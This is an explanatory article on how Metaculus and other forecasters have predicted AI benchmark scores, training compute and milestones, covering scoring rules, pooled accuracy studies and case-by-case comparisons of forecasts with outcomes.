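# Metaculus questions on AI benchmarks, training compute and technical milestones

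## How the questions are asked and scored, and how accurate they have been overall

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform, started by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, where members of the public estimate the chances of future events and the size of future quantities. Users submit probabilities directly instead of trading as they would in a prediction market. Metaculus combines these into one public forecast and scores each user once the outcome is known. Artificial intelligence is one of its main subjects. Since about 2020, users have forecast how well AI systems will do on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), how much computation the largest training runs will use, when AI will reach certain coding milestones, and who will win a well-known bet on the Turing test. The forecasts are dated and stay on the site, so anyone can check them later.

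Thousands of people forecast on Metaculus, but a single AI question can attract relatively few of them. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports between 25 and 100 forecasters per question in a tournament with cash prizes that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Metaculus also has a team of paid Pro Forecasters and compares their forecasts with those of AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a near tie, with ten Pros finishing 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best of 274 bots. The Pros had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus leaves bots out of its public aggregate by default, so the crowd forecasts are still meant to be human.

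### Questions, aggregates and resolutions

On a yes/no question, each user gives a probability, such as 35%. On a numeric or date question, the user draws a curve that spreads the forecast over a range of values. Some ranges have open ends, so the answer can fall outside them. For example, "When will a SpaceX Super Heavy Booster fly?" resolved as later than 29 March 2022, the last date in the range.

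A question group puts several related questions on one page, often about the same quantity at different dates. Metaculus scores each date as a separate question, so one wrong idea about a trend can add several misses to a count of hits and misses.

The main number on each page is the community prediction, a median of users' current forecasts that gives recent forecasts more weight. A single extreme forecast hardly moves it. If three equally weighted forecasts are 80%, 60% and 20%, the median is 60%; if the person at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%. For numbers and dates, the page also shows the 25th and 75th percentiles of the crowd's distribution. About half of all outcomes should fall between them, in the interquartile range, if the crowd is well calibrated. Until November 2024, Metaculus also had a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good records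 and pushed probabilities away from 50%. Some of the accuracy studies used it.

Every question has resolution criteria, the written rules that define which outcomes count and which source settles the answer. Only Metaculus administrators can enter the recorded answer, called the resolution, and they follow the text of the criteria even where the background notes on the page conflict with it. Some questions end without an answer. Administrators mark these "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "annulled" when the facts are clear but the wording does not cover them or a key assumption has failed. Metaculus introduced annulment in April 2023, so older questions are marked "ambiguous" in both cases. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%.

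Metaculus states in its *Question writing* guide that it rejects any question that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough. This rule favours questions about figures already published in tables, such as leaderboard scores and counts of papers, over questions such as whether AI has become useful.

### Checking a forecast

Judging one of these forecasts takes four steps.

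1. Read the resolution criteria, including the fine print on which systems, sources and dates count.
2. Pick the date of the forecast, early enough that the answer was still open.
3. Establish the outcome under those criteria, which may differ from what the headlines suggest.
4. Compare the outcome with the forecast: with the median and the interquartile range for a number or a date, with the probability for a yes/no question.

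One question in the Open Philanthropy tournament was about COCO, a benchmark on which software has to locate objects in photographs. Users forecast the best score any system would reach by 14 January 2022. When the question closed, about a year before that date, the Metaculus Prediction had a median of 58.9 and an interquartile range of 57.6 to 62.1. The best score turned out to be 63.3, above that range, so the forecasters underestimated progress.

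A less straightforward question in the same tournament concerned WikiText-103, a test of how well a model predicts the next word. The question restricted how the models could be trained, but the public leaderboard that most people would have consulted included models that broke the restriction. A forecaster who overlooked the restriction could have predicted the leaderboard correctly and still been wrong about how the question resolved.

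### The scoring rules

For yes/no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens, and picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average.

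Even an ideal forecaster, who gives each event its true probability *p*, would have an average Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) rather than zero. That is 0.09 for events at 90% and 0.21 for events at 30%. A middling score may therefore mean poor forecasters or hard questions, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

Accuracy also depends heavily on when the forecast was made. Many questions stay open until the answer is nearly public, when forecasters can draw on the news. The closing forecast, the last one before the question shuts, will then look excellent but provide little evidence of foresight. Across all subjects, *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (2023) gives the community prediction a Brier score of 0.160 when a tenth of a question's life had passed and 0.127 averaged over the whole life. A reader commenting on Grilo (2023), *Exploring Metaculus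 community predictions*, got 0.092 from the site's track-record page, using its default setting, which scores the forecast at resolution. All three scores are for the same crowd on nearly the same questions. A closing forecast is better evidence of foresight when the question shut long before the answer arrived, as in the COCO case.

Numeric and date forecasts need a different measure. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats a distribution as a series of yes/no forecasts about whether the answer will be below 10, below 11, below 12, and so on through the range, then averages their Brier scores. As with the Brier score, lower is better. A forecast does well if most of its probability is near the outcome, and a near miss scores better than a distant one.

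The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome or, for a numeric question, of the height of the forecast curve at that outcome. Higher is better, and the penalty for misplaced certainty is severe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%, which adds 0.009 to the score if the forecast is right and subtracts a further 2.3 if it is wrong. Because the score depends only on the forecast at the actual outcome, a narrow numeric forecast that just misses can get a very bad log score and a decent CRPS.

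### Three pooled studies

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, collected all 259 AI questions on the site in 2021. For each question, Dillon used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through the question's life, which avoids the closing-forecast problem. Most of the questions had not resolved, so the usable sample was much smaller.

There were 41 resolved yes/no questions on whether some development would happen by a set date. The community's probabilities add up to about 17 expected yes-resolutions, but only 11 questions resolved yes. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, a count that low would occur about 2.5% of the time. The true figure is higher because AI questions are not independent, and a period of slow progress can make several resolve no. The community's Brier score was 0.203. A forecast of 27% on every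 question, chosen with hindsight, would have scored slightly better, at 0.196, so the community had little success in telling likely developments from unlikely ones.

Forecasts on numeric questions were less accurate. Of 16 outcomes, eight fell on the faster or less safe side of the forecast and eight on the slower or safer side, so there was no bias in either direction. But only two outcomes, both counts of research papers, fell inside the interquartile range, where eight would be expected. With independent questions and well-calibrated ranges, so few would fall inside only about once in 500 tries. Forecasters were far too confident, and Dillon's evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that they expected AI developments too soon, which is weak.

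In the larger analysis, published in 2023, Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus scored 64 resolved yes/no questions and 88 numeric and date questions, averaging each forecast over the time it stood. On yes/no questions, the community prediction scored 0.207, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. On the numeric and date questions, its CRPS was 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the range. The Metaculus Prediction did better than the community prediction on yes/no questions (0.182) and slightly worse on the rest (0.103).

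The Metaculus team concluded that forecasters did better on numeric questions than on yes/no questions. I would not rely on that comparison, because a CRPS averages in many easy implied yes/no questions near the ends of the range, and whoever sets the range decides how many there are. There is stronger evidence that forecasters beat a baseline that spreads probability evenly across the range. When the team resampled the questions, forecasters did as badly as that baseline in fewer than one run in a thousand.

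### The "near chance" dispute

Their analysis was a rebuttal to Grilo, who a few weeks earlier had found a community Brier score of 0.237 for the category "artificial intelligence" on Metaculus' track-record page and written that the predictions "perform close to randomly". Metaculus answered that this category held only some of its AI questions and that the score for the full set was 0.207. It also ran a simulation, which showed that even if the community's probabilities had been exactly right, it would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because so many of the questions were uncertain.

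The correction about the sample is fair. The simulation shows that the forecasts may have been well calibrated, but well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If 40% of a set of questions resolve yes, a crowd that forecasts 40% on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't.

A better test is whether the community beats a simple rule. On Grilo's narrower category it did not quite do so, because a constant forecast of 36.5%, the average outcome, would have scored 0.232. But that average could be known only after the questions resolved. In a follow-up, *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors*, the rule used only the share of earlier questions in the same categories that had resolved yes when each new question appeared. On AI questions it scored 0.248, and the community did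 better, at 0.210. According to the same article, someone would score 0.210 by giving 54% to every event that happens and 46% to every event that does not. On all subjects together, the community's 0.127 corresponds to 64% and 36%.

### Too slow on benchmarks, too fast on the rest

Prieto used the Open Philanthropy tournament to test whether forecasters leaned toward fast or slow progress. Neither Grilo nor the Metaculus team tested this. Of the tournament's 111 questions, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, all of them numeric. Prieto tested the Metaculus Prediction at the time each question closed, which was between four months and two years before the resolution date.

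Forecasts on the 69 questions showed no bias overall because biases in opposite directions on different types of question cancelled out. Progress on benchmarks was faster than forecast, while computing hardware grew more slowly and fewer new research papers appeared than forecast. Economic indicators, such as technology firms' share prices, were also lower than forecast, but the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance.

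| Type of question | Questions | Above the interquartile range (faster) | Inside | Below (slower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Research papers | 17 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Computing | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| All | 69 | 15 | 31 | 23 |

Outside the benchmarks, no outcome was faster than the range. Of 69 outcomes, 31 fell inside it, which is close to the desired half and far better than Dillon's two of 16.

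Many of the benchmark misses happened because forecasters clustered around the existing record when months passed without a new one. On PASCAL-Context, a test of labelling every region of a photograph, the interquartile range of forecasts for June 2021 ran from 58.94 to 59.01, and the outcome was 60.50. The long-run trend would have suggested something like this modest improvement, but the crowd had left almost no room for any. Some of the overestimates also had outside causes. The worst misses on computing concerned graphics card performance per dollar, and card prices had shot up because of the pandemic supply shortage and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

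Prieto found an average log score of 0.701, against 2.17 for all resolved numeric and date questions on the site, and wrote that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance". Mühlbacher replied that Metaculus questions normally close near their resolution, when forecasting is easy, whereas 32 of these 69 AI questions closed more than a year ahead. Comparing log scores at close therefore compares long-range forecasts with last-minute ones, and Mühlbacher suggested averaging scores over each question's life instead. Prieto accepted this as an important caveat if the usual gap between close and resolution was as short as Mühlbacher implied. The objection is good, so the difference in scores should not count as evidence that Metaculus forecasters are especially bad at predicting AI.

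Mühlbacher also questioned another figure, that about 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread of probability. That share isn't necessarily weak, because even a perfect forecast does worse than an even spread when an unlikely outcome occurs. For the sum of two dice, a perfect forecast beats an even spread only two times in three.

### Why the studies disagree about bias

Forecasters seem to have expected too much on Dillon's yes/no questions and too little on the tournament's benchmark questions, but the two results are compatible. Dillon's yes/no questions ran for less than a year, with a median of 77 days, and asked whether a particular development would happen by a deadline. Such a question can resolve No for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. In some cases nobody seemed to have tried the task, and in one the result existed but its makers had not submitted it to a journal, which the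 criteria required. A benchmark record, by contrast, can only stay the same or rise, and any lab can raise it. The two studies also used different aggregates and took forecasts at different times, one a quarter of the way through each question and the other at the close.

Date questions that have already resolved skew early, because a question whose event comes late may stay open for decades. Of Dillon's 41 date questions, only seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the median forecast, but the skew means this isn't good evidence that AI was progressing faster than the crowd expected. To account for this, Dillon also counted the unresolved questions. Of five events that the crowd had thought at least 75% likely to have happened by then, two had.

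Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured the effect in 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions from all subjects. Only 35 had resolved before a scheduled date that was still in the future, but including them raised the observed frequency of yes, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. Dropping every question whose scheduled date has not yet passed, even if it has already resolved, removes the bias. For AI milestones, this excludes a lot of data, because many of the interesting questions run to 2030 and beyond.

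### Missing answers and the record since 2023

All of these tallies depend on someone entering the answers. After Dillon posted the analysis, the person who wrote many of the unresolved AI questions got in touch and spoke of resolving up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but eighteen months later this had not happened. Forty is a lot compared with the 64 resolved questions Dillon had. The gaps are also unlikely to be random, since people notice an event more readily than a missed deadline. Judging by the comments on one of Dillon's overdue date questions, the event had arguably occurred, and counting it would change the tally from two out of five to three out of five.

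People still complain about how questions are resolved. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in November that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". He makes the remark in passing and groups Metaculus with markets where people have money at stake in the wording. The accusation of bad faith seems unfair to Metaculus, whose administrators resolve questions by the written text so that all forecasters face the same rule. But the frustration is understandable, because resolving by the text will sometimes give an answer to a question that nobody meant to ask.

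Nobody appears to have repeated the pooled studies of Metaculus' AI questions since 2023. A newer study would be useful because most of the tournament questions came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) still called for systematic tracking of accuracy on AI milestones six to 24 months out. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a community Brier score of 0.084 on 568 resolved yes/no questions, but these were not specifically about AI.

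The closest recent evidence comes from other groups of forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey by the group AI Digest. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on most of five benchmarks and clearly too low on one. They also expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium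 Prize problems in mathematics that year, and according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September.

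## Forecasts of benchmark scores, from MATH and MMLU to FrontierMath

In the tournament that Prieto studied, benchmarks were the one area where progress was faster than forecast. The best-documented example of this outside the tournament involves two tests of language models, MATH and MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021. MATH consists of high-school competition problems, and the model must produce the answer instead of choosing from a list. A PhD student at Berkeley got about 75% right. MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level.

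### The 2021 forecasts on Hypermind

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and one of MATH's creators, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Its forecasters predicted the best score any system would have credibly achieved on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The record on MATH was 6.9% at the time. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised by how high the 2025 figure was.

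Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the first set of forecasts with the results. The best MATH score by June 2022 was 50.3%, which meant that nearly all the progress forecasters had expected over four years happened in one. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecast distributions. The forecasts for the other two benchmarks, on images and video, were closer. Progress was somewhat slower than forecast on the image benchmark, which tests whether deliberately altered pictures fool a model.

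Google published the 50.3% MATH score, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If it had published a day later, the record would have been about 7% and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Their distribution was still flawed, because it gave almost no probability to a jump. The MMLU result didn't depend on such close timing, since that record dated from March.

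Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider forecast would have brought the MMLU result inside Lifland's 90% interval. For MATH, Lifland was 90% sure that the result would still have been above the 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a MATH forecast with no limit on its width. The June 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

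### The June 2023 round on Metaculus

In July 2022 the same questions were open on Metaculus, and Steinhardt published a personal forecast alongside the crowd's. Each question would resolve to the highest score reported by 30 June 2023 in a paper or an official lab announcement, even if the model was not public. For MATH, developers could train the model in any way that did not use the test set. Steinhardt would settle ambiguous cases, and admitted that being both forecaster and judge was "a bit sketchy". For MMLU, developers could not train specifically on the dataset, with a public leaderboard as the reference in case of doubt.

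The forecasts to judge are those from mid-July 2022, almost a year before the deadline. The Metaculus median for MATH was 74%, with a 75th percentile of 83%. Steinhardt's median was about one percentage point lower. Steinhardt's and the Metaculus crowd's forecasts for MMLU were also close.

Steinhardt calculated that the MATH record had been rising by about 2.9 points a month and would reach 85.1% after another year at that pace. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early jump, and at 60% of the earlier pace the record would reach about 71%. Steinhardt also listed improvements that a lab could easily make, could easily imagine them adding 14 points, and put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%.

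On MMLU, DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva scored 75% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, compared with Chinchilla's 54.9%. A system that matched Minerva in those subjects and Chinchilla in the rest would gain (75 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points over Chinchilla and score 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was lower, at 72.5%.

The outcomes were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MMLU score was GPT-4's, and the MATH score came from a version of GPT-4 trained further on mathematics, described in OpenAI's paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The Metaculus median for MATH was 4.4 points too high. The MATH outcome was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU outcome at the 66th, and Steinhardt judged the Metaculus crowd's forecasts slightly more accurate than his own. Both sets of forecasts were good, though two questions are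 too few to show much skill. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU outcome fell far outside their range for the second year running.

Later forecasts were not always more accurate. The closing forecast on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3% for June 2023, with an interquartile range of 70.7% to 79.5%. The outcome fell just outside that range, and the July 2022 forecast had been closer to it. The closing forecast on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6%, which was almost exactly right, but OpenAI had announced GPT-4's score in March 2023, more than three months before the deadline.

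### Scores that did not count

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* also reported a MATH score of nearly 80%, achieved by having a second model check each solution and pick the best one. Steinhardt disqualified that result because the training had used data that the rules did not allow. If it had counted, the outcome would have been near the top of the closing range instead of just below it.

It was less clear whether models could use calculators. In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. A reader asked Steinhardt why this would not count, since nothing in the Metaculus criteria seemed to exclude it. One of the people behind the dataset answered that the ban on calculators came from an early 2022 comment under an older Metaculus question, and might never have been added to Steinhardt's. The ban made sense, because many of these problems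 become much easier if a program can try a thousand possible answers, and the human contestants had no calculators. But the criteria did not mention it, and in July 2022 Steinhardt himself had treated a calculator as a possible source of improvement.

The 84.3% score came too late for the June 2023 deadline. In July 2022 the Metaculus median for June 2024 was 83%, so AI had passed that forecast ten months early if calculators were allowed. Without them, the record was still 69.6%, and the forecast looked ambitious.

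It is unclear whether Metaculus has entered answers for June 2024 and June 2025 on these questions. The July 2022 medians for June 2025 were 88% on MATH and 93% on MMLU. The MATH forecast was probably too low, since OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95% in September 2024 and the best score to date cannot fall. The forecast was still far better than the 52% that Hypermind's forecasters had predicted a year earlier for the same date.

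A separate question, Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), ran from December 2021 to 1 January 2025. It resolved at 94.8%, close to the final forecast of 95% (interquartile range 92.9% to 97.1%). o1's score had been public for months by then, so forecasters needed little foresight to get this close.

### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted risks to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Participants also forecast MATH and MMLU scores for 2024 and 2030, but not for 2023, so Steinhardt had no outcomes to score these forecasts against when he compared forecasters in the summer of 2023.

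Steinhardt used Metaculus' newer forecasts for 2024 as a proxy for the actual scores. By those forecasts, the MMLU score had a 50% chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance of exceeding the AI experts'. For MATH the chances were 25% and 15%. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters had put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at just 55%, apparently because they had not expected a result like Minerva's. In Steinhardt's ranking of the forecasters, Metaculus and Steinhardt were about equal at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and, last, Hypermind.

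The middle of this ranking is weaker than the ends, because Steinhardt used one group's forecasts to grade the others. Real outcomes later supported the order of experts and superforecasters, however. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
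| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four. The superforecasters' disadvantage was specific to AI, since the two groups were almost equally accurate over the 38 questions that had resolved across all subjects. On those questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The tournament did not include the Metaculus crowd, so its results do not show whether Metaculus belonged at the top of Steinhardt's list.

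### The forecasts for 2025

Metaculus and the AI Digest survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, asked the same benchmark questions for the end of 2025. The survey's 421 respondents were mostly early-career people with some AI experience, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Very few Metaculus users answered the benchmark questions.

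Four of the survey's benchmarks were:

- RE-Bench, seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, where 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 that of an expert's reference solution
- Cybench, 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions
- OSWorld, several hundred everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document
- FrontierMath, several hundred original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days

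Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had 15 forecasters by February 2025. Its *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had ten that month, and its *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had eight that winter.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Survey median | Metaculus median (interquartile range) | Outcome |
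|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | no dated forecast | 1.13 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 70.3% (59.3–80.0) | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 70.8% (62.3–80.1) | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 65.7% (52.0–78.5) | 40.7% |

Metaculus forecasts were closer than the survey's on Cybench and OSWorld but much further off on FrontierMath. At some point before the deadline, 16 forecasters on the Metaculus question *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024) predicted a score of 0.933 on RE-Bench, which was too low. With crowds this small, one or two people can move the median a long way, so these results are weak evidence about Metaculus as a whole.

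The survey underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. After reading the few dozen explanations that respondents gave, Epoch AI suggested two reasons. Many respondents argued that the tasks were hard without extending the existing trend in scores. Many also expected labs to keep quiet about high scores, because evidence that a model could hack would bring unwelcome scrutiny. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey also understated the best existing score, giving it as 35% when the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The organisers did not know about that result when they ran the survey.

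Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the recorded outcome was 66.3%. A later correction to 72.6% doubled the error, from about 6 points to almost 13. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live websites, so the score that respondents saw in 2024 and the one at the end of 2025 did not come from quite the same test. The RE-Bench outcome covered only five of the seven tasks, and untested newer models might have done better.

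### FrontierMath before and after o3

The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right, but it combined two groups whose medians were both wrong. On 20 December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported a FrontierMath score of about 25%, when the previous record was 2%. People who answered before the announcement had a median about 30 points too low, and o3 had passed their forecast for the end of 2025 before that year began. Those who answered afterwards had a median about 10 points too high. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, roughly two-thirds of the forecasters on its leaderboard answered after the o3 announcement. A different split would have changed the combined median and might have made it less accurate.

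In February 2025, the Metaculus crowd, which had also seen o3, forecast a score 25 points too high. Even the crowd's 25th percentile, 52%, was well above the outcome. A Harvard student group that forecast the question separately on Metaculus predicted an even higher score, 72.5%. Epoch AI's reviewer had also expected a score clearly above 50%, and attributed the error partly to reading too much into o3's sudden jump.

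Part of that jump came from who did the testing. OpenAI measured o3's 25% itself, while the survey's organisers used Epoch AI's tests for the final answer. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%. OpenAI also paid for the development of FrontierMath and, as Epoch AI discloses, has exclusive access to some of the problems. Forecasters who started from 25% were using OpenAI's measurements to predict Epoch AI's.

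Scores then rose slowly for most of the year. Epoch AI reported in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) that the best single run it had seen by mid-October scored 29%. Scores rose quickly in the last ten weeks, to a final 40.7%. By the time Metaculus had 22 forecasters on the question, its estimate had fallen to 42.4%.

The February forecast missed the score by 25 points but was less than nine months early. Todd puts the best FrontierMath score at 94% by September 2026, so AI must have passed the forecast 65.7% in the first nine months of that year. When scores are in the middle of the range and rising quickly, a modest timing error causes a large score error on a question with a fixed deadline.

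### Humanity's Last Exam and the results for 2026

Forecasters also overestimated AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects. In the spring of 2025, 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) gave a median of 64.6% for the best score before 2026, with an interquartile range of 50.6% to 75.1%. The median later fell to 55.4%, then to 49.5% late in the year.

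The answer Metaculus recorded is unclear, but Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) gives a good indication of where scores stood. It lists the top score on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard as 38.3% on 2 February 2026, a month after the Metaculus deadline. If Metaculus used a comparable figure, the spring forecast was about 26 points too high, and even the late-2025 range, which started at 44.7%, was too high. Other published scores could lead to a different answer, because results on this exam depend on whether a model may search the web and whether the test includes the questions that have images.

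These two misses, on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, broke the older pattern of forecasts that were too slow, but the change did not last. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute and predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel predicted. AI passed that before the end of 2025. Todd had not expected 97% until 2030, but the score was 94% by September 2026.

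Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, had a similar experience with forecasts made in January 2026. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that the forecast for how long a software task AI could complete already looked clearly too conservative by early March. Cotra's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year also seemed wrong by the summer, although the case was more ambiguous on a closer look.

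Todd's explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024 and forecasters were unsure whether the faster trend would last. Todd had often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd had also thought about benchmark scores in the wrong units. At low scores, progress tends to multiply, so a rise from 2% to 4% corresponds to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will therefore underestimate early progress, even if the underlying trend never changes.

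## Forecasts of training compute and model size

Benchmark scores rose partly because developers trained larger models with far more computation. Metaculus users have also forecast training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside a model. Prieto's finding that forecasters overestimated progress in computing concerned supercomputers and chip prices, so it does not show how well they forecast training runs.

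### Estimating compute that nobody has published

The basic unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Older Metaculus questions use the petaFLOPS-day, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one petaFLOPS-day is 8.64×10¹⁹ FLOP.

Developers of leading models rarely publish total training compute, but outsiders can estimate it in two ways. The first uses the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data: two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 1.75×10¹¹ × 3×10¹¹ = 3.15×10²³ FLOP. The blogger Derek Jones gives almost the same total, 3,640 petaFLOPS-days.

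The second method estimates compute from the hardware. Suppose a company says it used 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 45 days. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, but chips sit idle much of the time until data arrives, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable assumption. The run would then have used about 4.7×10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, uses such methods in a public database. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the database covered more than 3,700 models in November 2026. According to Our World in Data, which republishes the figures, Epoch AI is 90% sure that a "confident" estimate is within a factor of three of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of ten, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The 30,000-chip disclosure would support a "confident" estimate. For a speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP, the 90%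 range is about 3×10²⁴ to 3×10²⁷ FLOP.

### The maximum-compute question

An early Metaculus question, *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations*, asked whether a training run would use 6.02×10²³ operations by the end of 2018. The 141 forecasters gave this a 40% chance, and the question resolved no. Two years later, GPT-3 used only about half that many operations.

Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) opened on 14 January 2021, when GPT-3 was the obvious reference point. Forecasters predicted the record as of several later dates, and they had a well-known trend to extend. OpenAI found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, a growth rate of about elevenfold a year, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. Growth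 has since slowed to four to five times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*.

Metaculus has recorded at least three results:

| Result (petaFLOPS-days) | FLOP | Probable model |
|---|---|---|
| 13,500 | 1.2×10²⁴ | Megatron-Turing NLG 530B (Microsoft and Nvidia, 2021) |
| 31,700 | 2.7×10²⁴ | Minerva 540B (Google, 2022) |
| 321,000 | 2.8×10²⁵ | no clear match |

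The first two figures agree closely with Epoch AI's estimates for those models. Minerva, whose MATH score surprised forecasters in 2022, is also the reference model for that year in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which draws on Epoch AI's data. The third figure, 321,000 petaFLOPS-days, is harder to match to a model because it falls between the totals for GPT-4 (about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, or 230,000 petaFLOPS-days) and Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023 (about 5×10²⁵ FLOP, or 580,000 petaFLOPS-days). Outsiders estimated both totals, so the third figure could come from an earlier or later estimate for either model.

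The accuracy of the forecasts is difficult to judge. One forecast, from 43 forecasters, had a median of 16,980 petaFLOPS-days and an interquartile range of 7,718 to 37,330. Metaculus displayed it beside a result of 321,000 in October 2024 and beside a result of 13,500 in December 2024. The forecast was good if the result was 13,500, which is slightly below the median, but too low by a factor of 19 if it was 321,000.

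The smaller result more plausibly matches this forecast. Metaculus gave the crowd a positive score, meaning that it beat an even spread of probability over the range. If the outcome had been 321,000, a forecast with so little probability near that value would probably have lost to an even spread. But the score averages over the whole life of the question, and the crowd may have held other views earlier. Without a date for each row, neither pairing should count as a hit or a miss.

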